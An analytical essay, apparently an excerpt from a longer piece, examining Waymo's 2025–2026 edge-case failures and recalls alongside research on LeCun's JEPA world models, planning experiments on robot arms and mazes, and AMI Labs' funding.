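In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) recounts. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait.

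The cars could handle one dead light, but unusually, hundreds failed together. An estimate that treats rare events as independent would miss this. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every five hours. On average, three or four assistants are busy. If a power cut makes each car need that help every ten minutes, the company needs 100 assistants. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. This might help in any power cut, but not in an earthquake that also blocks roads. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also mentions traffic disruption during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, which may have had a different cause.

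The floods exposed a different weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April.

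The car detected the danger from the flood but responded too weakly. Lack of data may still have been part of the problem, since few cars are ever driven into deep water.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars before it had a fix for how they drive. As an interim remedy, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. About two weeks after the recall, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Such a restriction covers a whole class of cases at once if someone can predict where the water will be, but it leaves passengers without service when it rains hard.

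### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones were Waymo's biggest problem in 2026. An early sign came in April 2024. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported that a Waymo pulled over in a coned-off area by a freeway ramp in San Francisco, others followed it, and six Waymos got stuck. At the time, Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver.

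The later incidents happened on the freeways themselves. Waymo described the spring cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn cases appear in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures |
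| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Paused freeway service, updated the software and returned from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Narrowed freeway operations on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then halted freeway service across the US |

Waymo's software update after the May incidents was meant to address the whole class of failure. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available. The failure still recurred within about three months of the cars' return.

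California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the construction zones and a car that had tried to get past police vehicles slowing traffic. By 20 November, Waymo had issued another recall for closed lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

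The incidents at road works are the best evidence for LeCun's argument in Waymo's record. Road works are common, but crews lay out cones, signs and vehicles differently each time, and the cars evidently hadn't learned a rule that covered all the layouts. Waymo is very well funded, yet several rounds of fixes and restrictions failed to stop the incidents.

None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision, but eleven is too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. Several of the cars entered the same zone together, so the incidents weren't independent and the 95% upper limit on the risk is higher than 24%.

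Another recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic. In May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. A human driver would know that the officer was still there. LeCun would probably say the car lacked background knowledge about the world, but Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November without replacing the whole system. The company has identified only one collision from this fault, so it will take time to find out whether the update works.

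### How operators live with the tail

Waymo's cars run only in areas and conditions that the company has approved, much as LeCun recommended in 2019, so they don't have to handle every situation a human driver might meet. They carry detailed maps and have laser and radar sensors as well as cameras. If the software can't continue, it is supposed to bring the car to a safe stop. But stopping isn't always harmless, as the power cut showed, and on a freeway it can be dangerous.

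Remote assistance deals with some of the remaining situations. Waymo describes it as a way for the car to get more information from a person in "challenging or uncommon situations". Marcus argued in 2023 that such cars still needed a "nanny". He mentioned ten cars that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with the people supervising them.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers remote assistance essential. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, sets four conditions for it to work:

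- The car has to know when to ask for help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The company has to keep assistants' mistakes acceptably rare, because the car often can't detect them.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar cases. According to Waymo's filing on the San Antonio flood, the car detected the water and drove on. The filing doesn't mention a request for help. In the Austin case, the car did request help, but the assistant gave a wrong answer. During the power cut, the cars sent requests faster than people could answer them.

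Waymo also uses its fleet to find rare cases. A person driving 13,000 miles a year might drive for 60 years without seeing an event that happens once in a million miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week encounters one about twice a week. Once engineers have a fix, they can send it to every car, whereas what a human driver learns mostly stays with that driver. But a mistake spreads just as widely, as it did with the August 2025 release.

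Waymo uses simulation for events too rare or dangerous to wait for. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But these simulations test the software only on crashes caused by human mistakes, not on those caused by software errors, such as wrongly judging that the car is blocking a school bus.

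In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Google DeepMind's scene generator Genie 3. It can produce camera and laser data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can use these scenes to check that a car stops for an elephant. It is harder to know whether a generated flood behaves like a real one, because the generator is also a trained network and few recordings show cars in deep water.

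### Does more driving data help?

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study from 2025, plotted curves much like those LeCun had cited in 2022 as grounds for pessimism. The researchers trained transformer networks on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how other road users would move and to plan the car's own path. The loss fell as a power law of the computing power used for training. Performance in closed-loop simulation, where the car's choices affect what happens next, also improved. As computing power grew, the best results came from increasing model size 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data.

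Scaling therefore works gradually for driving, as it does for language. The study doesn't show whether it works fast enough to meet LeCun's target, because rare cases such as flooded roads barely affect the average loss.

Waymo has also released a dataset of rare situations, the *Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving* (2025). Its 4,021 short recordings show kinds of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. People rate the car's possible paths, since an unusual situation can have more than one good response. The dataset is a fairer test of Premise 2 than average loss. But 0.03% is about one in 3,300, and the failures that worry regulators can be hundreds or thousands of times rarer.

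The crash record and the recalls can't show whether learning alone is enough. Waymo achieves its low crash rates by combining learned networks with maps, laser sensors, designed priorities, weather restrictions and remote assistants, additions of the kind LeCun had already allowed for. The school bus fault likewise came from a change in prediction combined with a designed feature, and Waymo hasn't published enough about its software to show whether a learned or a hand-written part let the car drive into the flood.

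### Safer on average, with edge cases unsolved

Koopman thinks the industry is unlikely to solve rare cases through training in the foreseeable future. New situations will always arise, and many are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it around. Training data may include plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs without teaching a car this difference.

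He also doubts that retraining always fixes a known problem. He cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses, and speculates that networks trained to do the whole driving task may be hard to correct. Waymo attributes the 2025 fault to a specific conflict between priorities, so his speculation may not apply to that case.

Koopman counts any mistake without an equipment fault as an edge case, on the grounds that the car must have been under-trained on something. This definition is too broad to test Premise 2, because no such mistake could count against the premise. His argument about the number of rare combinations is much stronger, and the cars' trouble with construction zones fits it well.

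Marcus called it "insane" in 2023 to expand driverless services without a well-tested solution to edge cases. Cruise, one of the two companies he was writing about, has since lost its permits to run driverless cars in California, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly. Waymo went on to drive about 264 million more miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Marcus was right that new problems would keep appearing, but at Waymo they haven't led to the injury rate his warning suggested.

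This is possible because most crashes don't happen in strange situations. Suppose 90% of human injury crashes happen in ordinary situations and 10% in odd ones. If a car avoids 95% of the ordinary crashes but has k times as many crashes as people in odd situations, its crash rate relative to theirs is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × k

With k = 3, the total is 0.345, so the car has about 65% fewer crashes even though it is three times as dangerous in odd situations. It would lose its overall advantage only if it were more than nine times as dangerous in those situations. Waymo's figures by crash type fit this pattern, since nearly half of the injury crashes it avoided were with other vehicles at intersections.

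The reply is more convincing for injuries than for deaths. A fault in rare situations could kill several people at once, for example if a car drove at speed into a group of road workers, and Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to rule out a higher death rate. The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Nearly everyone in the city benefits from fewer crashes at intersections, but construction workers face most of the danger from cars in closed lanes.

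California's regulator still lets Waymo carry passengers on the state's surface streets, but won't let it return to the freeways until it shows that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

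## Experiments with LeCun's alternative: world models and planning

LeCun's proposed solution for rare situations such as closed lanes and loose horses is a system that plans with a world model. His research groups have built such planners and run them on real robot arms. The planners work in laboratories that supplied no training data and in mazes with new layouts. But the best of them still fails in 30% to 40% of attempts to move a cup or a box, and the world models inside them also have weaknesses.

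### Predicting a summary of the scene

A world model could predict the next video frame pixel by pixel, but much of that effort would go into details nobody can predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 to avoid this. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one of the simplest versions, which works as follows:

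1. An encoder network turns each video frame into an embedding z, a list of 192 numbers.
2. A predictor network takes the current embedding and an action, and outputs a guess ẑ at the next frame's embedding.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance ‖ẑ − z‖² between the guess and the embedding of the frame that actually came next.

If the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, the predictor is always right but the model has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a penalty on embeddings that aren't spread out. They project the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measure how far the distribution of values along each one is from a bell curve. If the embeddings were all the same, the values would form a single spike and the penalty would be large.

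An encoder that dropped irrelevant detail would shorten the long tail, because it would give a horse at noon and a horse at dusk similar embeddings.

### Planning a trip that is not in the log

Suppose the hotel has a delivery trolley that runs along a corridor, with the kitchen at 0 metres, the lift at 4 and the laundry at 8. The log contains trips from the kitchen to the lift and from the lift to the laundry, but none from the kitchen to the laundry. Each move takes the trolley up to 2 metres in either direction, in whole metres. The model has learned from the log that a move of a metres takes the trolley from x to x + a. (A real JEPA would predict embeddings of camera images.)

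Someone now sends the trolley from the kitchen to the laundry. The planner tries sequences of four moves in the model and scores each by how far from the laundry it would end:

| Moves | Predicted end | Distance from the laundry |
|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, +1, 0 | 2 m | 6 m |
| +1, +2, +2, +1 | 6 m | 2 m |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 8 m | 0 m |

Planners usually don't try every sequence. A common method samples some at random, keeps the best few, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. The trolley then makes only the first move of the best sequence before the planner checks its position and plans again. If the wheels slip and the trolley moves only 1 metre, the planner starts from there and finds +2, +2, +2, +1.

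A network trained to copy logged trips has no example of this trip, though it might still generalise to it. The planner can complete the trip because it only has to combine familiar moves in a new way. If the hotel moved the laundry to 12 metres, in a wing the trolley had never entered, the plan would depend on whether x + a still gave the trolley's next position there.

### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

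In *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model in two stages. First, the encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They supplied the arm's movements but no information about the task or whether the arm had succeeded at it.

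This resembles LeCun's account of the teenage driver, who watches the world for years and then practises briefly. But the model needed a million hours of watching, which by LeCun's figures is about 15 times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake.

The researchers ran the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They gave it a picture of the goal and let it plan. For comparison, they used Octo, a network trained to imitate recorded robot movements, which they had fine-tuned on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from. Each figure covers 20 attempts:

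| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With 20 attempts, a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate between 56% and 94%. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also did part of the planning themselves by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of which showed the object in the robot's grip.

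They also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, as Waymo's simulator does. In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2 moved the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never moved either. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidates. This is good evidence that predicting embeddings makes planning faster, but weaker evidence that V-JEPA 2's predictions are better, because Cosmos had far fewer candidates to choose from.

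### Longer tasks, and robots trained by imitation

Without the intermediate pictures, V-JEPA 2's planner failed every time. To move a cup, the hand must first move away from its final position to fetch it, and a planner that considers only the next few moves rates this as a step in the wrong direction. Planning further ahead takes a lot of computation. With five possible moves at each step, the trolley has 625 possible sequences of four moves but about 10^14 sequences of 20.

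Prediction errors also build up over a long sequence, which Assran and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. LeCun's complaint about compounding errors therefore applies to his own world models too, although replanning after each action helps.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reduces both problems by adding a second, coarser predictor. This one works with summaries of whole series of movements and can predict two seconds ahead in one step instead of 16. Its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the ordinary planner. The paper compares this system with Octo and with two newer networks, π0-FAST-DROID and π0.5-DROID, which also learned to control robots from recorded examples but follow written instructions:

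| System | Goal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | One picture | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | Text | 52% | 18% |
| π0.5-DROID | Text | 68% | 36% |
| V-JEPA 2, ordinary planner | One picture | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, hierarchical planner | One picture | 70% | 60% |
| Octo | Picture plus a hand-made subgoal | 20% | 10% |
| V-JEPA 2, ordinary planner | Picture plus a hand-made subgoal | 80% | 80% |

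The last row shows that the world model's predictions were already good enough to move the objects, and that the ordinary planner had trouble finding the intermediate step. The comparison with Octo is closely matched because both systems received the same images.

The comparison with π0.5 is less even. π0.5 had an extra camera on the robot's wrist, but it needed a written goal, and the researchers tried several wordings before one worked. When told to put the cup on the table, the robot picked it up and put it back in the same place. The researchers eventually marked the target with a plate. The planner's lead is negligible on the cup but large enough to take seriously on the box. The planner also used about 1/77 as much training data. The researchers had no π0.5 results for a third task, opening and closing drawers, because Octo had already broken the drawer.

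The individual results fit the long-tail argument well. The 50 attempts with the cup used ten arrangements of start and goal, five times each. The hierarchical planner succeeded at least four times out of five on seven arrangements and failed at least four times out of five on the other three. Its 70% success rate therefore means it could handle about seven of the situations and not the other three. The paper's 95% interval, 55% to 82%, is calculated as if the 50 attempts were independent. Counting each arrangement as a single trial, with seven successes in ten, would widen the interval to roughly 35% to 93%.

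The same study has the most direct test of LeCun's conclusion. It trained systems on 25 simulated mazes and tested them on 20 new ones. The strongest system that learned to choose its moves directly was HIQL, a reinforcement-learning method:

| System | 5–8 cells to the goal | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| Ordinary planner | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| Hierarchical planner | 100% | 95% | 83% |

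The hierarchical planner did best at every distance, and its lead over HIQL grew with the length of the route. The ordinary planner had no such advantage on the longest routes, although an appendix gives 63% for a similar version. So planning helps a system recombine what it has learned if the search is good enough. But each new maze is made of the same walls and corridors as the old ones, so the test can't show how a planner would handle an unfamiliar kind of object.

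### What the embeddings keep

*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether models can tell physically possible events from impossible ones in videos. Each impossible event breaks one of four rules: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through one another. People are almost always right. Most of the models tested scored about 50%, the same as guessing, though newer models may do better. These rules matter in practice. The Waymo that moved forward after traffic blocked its view of a police officer, for example, got the first rule wrong.

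LeWorldModel passed an easier test. Maes and colleagues measured its surprise, meaning the gap between what it predicted and what happened next. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. A model that tracks physics and ignores appearance should behave this way. A planner could also use high surprise as a signal to slow down or call for help, but only after something unexpected had happened.

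Other results are less encouraging. V-JEPA 2 has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, so Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. An abstract representation should remove irrelevant variation such as camera position.

An encoder can also drop something important. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the general layout was right, but details such as the angle of the robot's hand were partly lost. According to *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a JEPA encoder in theory keeps only what affects the next state. But it can learn only what affected the next state in the recorded data. Whether a stop sign is on a pole or in a worker's hand rarely affects what happens next in driving video, so an encoder could learn to ignore it. Abstraction shortens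 the long tail by removing variation that never matters, but it may make the system worse in the rare cases where a usually irrelevant detail is decisive.

### World models have tails too

A world model is a trained network, so Premise 2 should apply to it too. Maes and colleagues say their method needs recorded data with "sufficient coverage" of how the environment behaves. Such data is hard to get if Premise 1 is true.

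Planning can even make matters worse, because the planner searches for actions with good predicted results, and some predictions look good only because they are wrong. Suppose the trolley has crossed a rug in the lobby only a few times, and the model wrongly predicts that it travels twice as far per move there. The planner will favor routes that cross the rug, while a system that copied old trips would rarely go near it.

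The more candidates a planner compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. Say the model gives a useless action a perfect score once in every 1,000 actions. V-JEPA 2's planner samples 800 candidates in each round. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 800 has a falsely perfect score is

1 − 0.999^800 ≈ 55%

Designers limit the search to reduce this problem. Assran and colleagues allowed the arm to move at most about 13 centimetres per action, because larger movements were less like those in the model's training data. The hierarchical planner likewise searches only within a range set by the movements in its training data. These limits keep the search to movements whose results the model predicts better, much as Waymo keeps its cars to approved areas. They don't help when the world changes and an ordinary movement has an unusual result.

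Most of these models also predict only one future. If a loose horse is equally likely to bolt left or right, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes' embeddings, which may not correspond to anything the horse could do. A planner that scores this average can't weigh a 1% chance of disaster against a small saving in time. Researchers have proposed a JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, says they have verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

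### Correcting the model while it runs

LeCun's group has raised this objection itself. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, says that a planner with inaccurate predictions "optimizes the wrong objective", and that small changes in the surroundings can substantially reduce performance. The proposed solution is to keep training the model while it is in use. After each action, the system compares the predicted embedding with the real one, makes one small adjustment to the last layers of its networks, and plans again. On the rug, the trolley would move less far than predicted, and after the adjustment the system would be less likely to plan routes over rugs.

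They tested this in simulation, with 150 episodes per setting. In one task, the system had to push a block into position. The model was trained on four block shapes and then tested on three new ones. The unadjusted model did much worse on the new shapes, and the adjustments nearly doubled its success rate. The adjustments also raised success by more than 20 percentage points on the familiar shapes, so the original model had room for improvement there too.

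The adjustments helped only a little when the researchers turned the block or its target marker red. Wang and colleagues think the model relied on colour to tell the two apart. When they converted its internal predictions into pictures, a red block could appear grey, its colour in training, and a new shape could appear as a similar one from training. The physics-video models that turned a blue ball into a blue square failed similarly. Predicting embeddings instead of pixels has evidently not removed the tendency to replace unfamiliar features with familiar ones.

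In a maze experiment, the researchers cut the moving object's mass to a fifth or increased the damping twentyfold. The model still did well without adjustment, perhaps because it takes the last three frames as input and can infer from them how the object is responding. This supports LeCun's hope that knowledge of motion carries over to new conditions, at least for simple changes whose effects appear immediately.

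AdaJEPA returns to its original settings at the start of each episode, so it has to relearn the same corrections every time. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies corrections that persist when the physics has changed permanently. Both systems learn from the results of their own actions, which may be too late for a car that misjudges the depth of a flood.

AdaJEPA comes closest to testing the long tail, but it tests only changes chosen in advance. None of the trials described here measures how often a planner fails on rare events as they occur in ordinary use. Even a planner that succeeded in all 150 episodes could still fail up to 2% of the time. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the architecture to driving. A fair test there would train a planner and an imitation-learning network on the same data, then compare them on the same rare scenes.

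### AMI Labs

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had no product or research results at the time, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the project "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product in three months.

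The company has since published research, including AdaJEPA, with New York University. It sometimes gets credit for other people's work. A list of headlines by French Tech Journal credits AMI with a robot planner that has a 70% success rate. This appears to be the hierarchical planner, whose paper lists Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown University, but not AMI. LeWorldModel doesn't list AMI either, although LeCun co-wrote it.

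AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine with partners. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models and co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, described the company as being in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.
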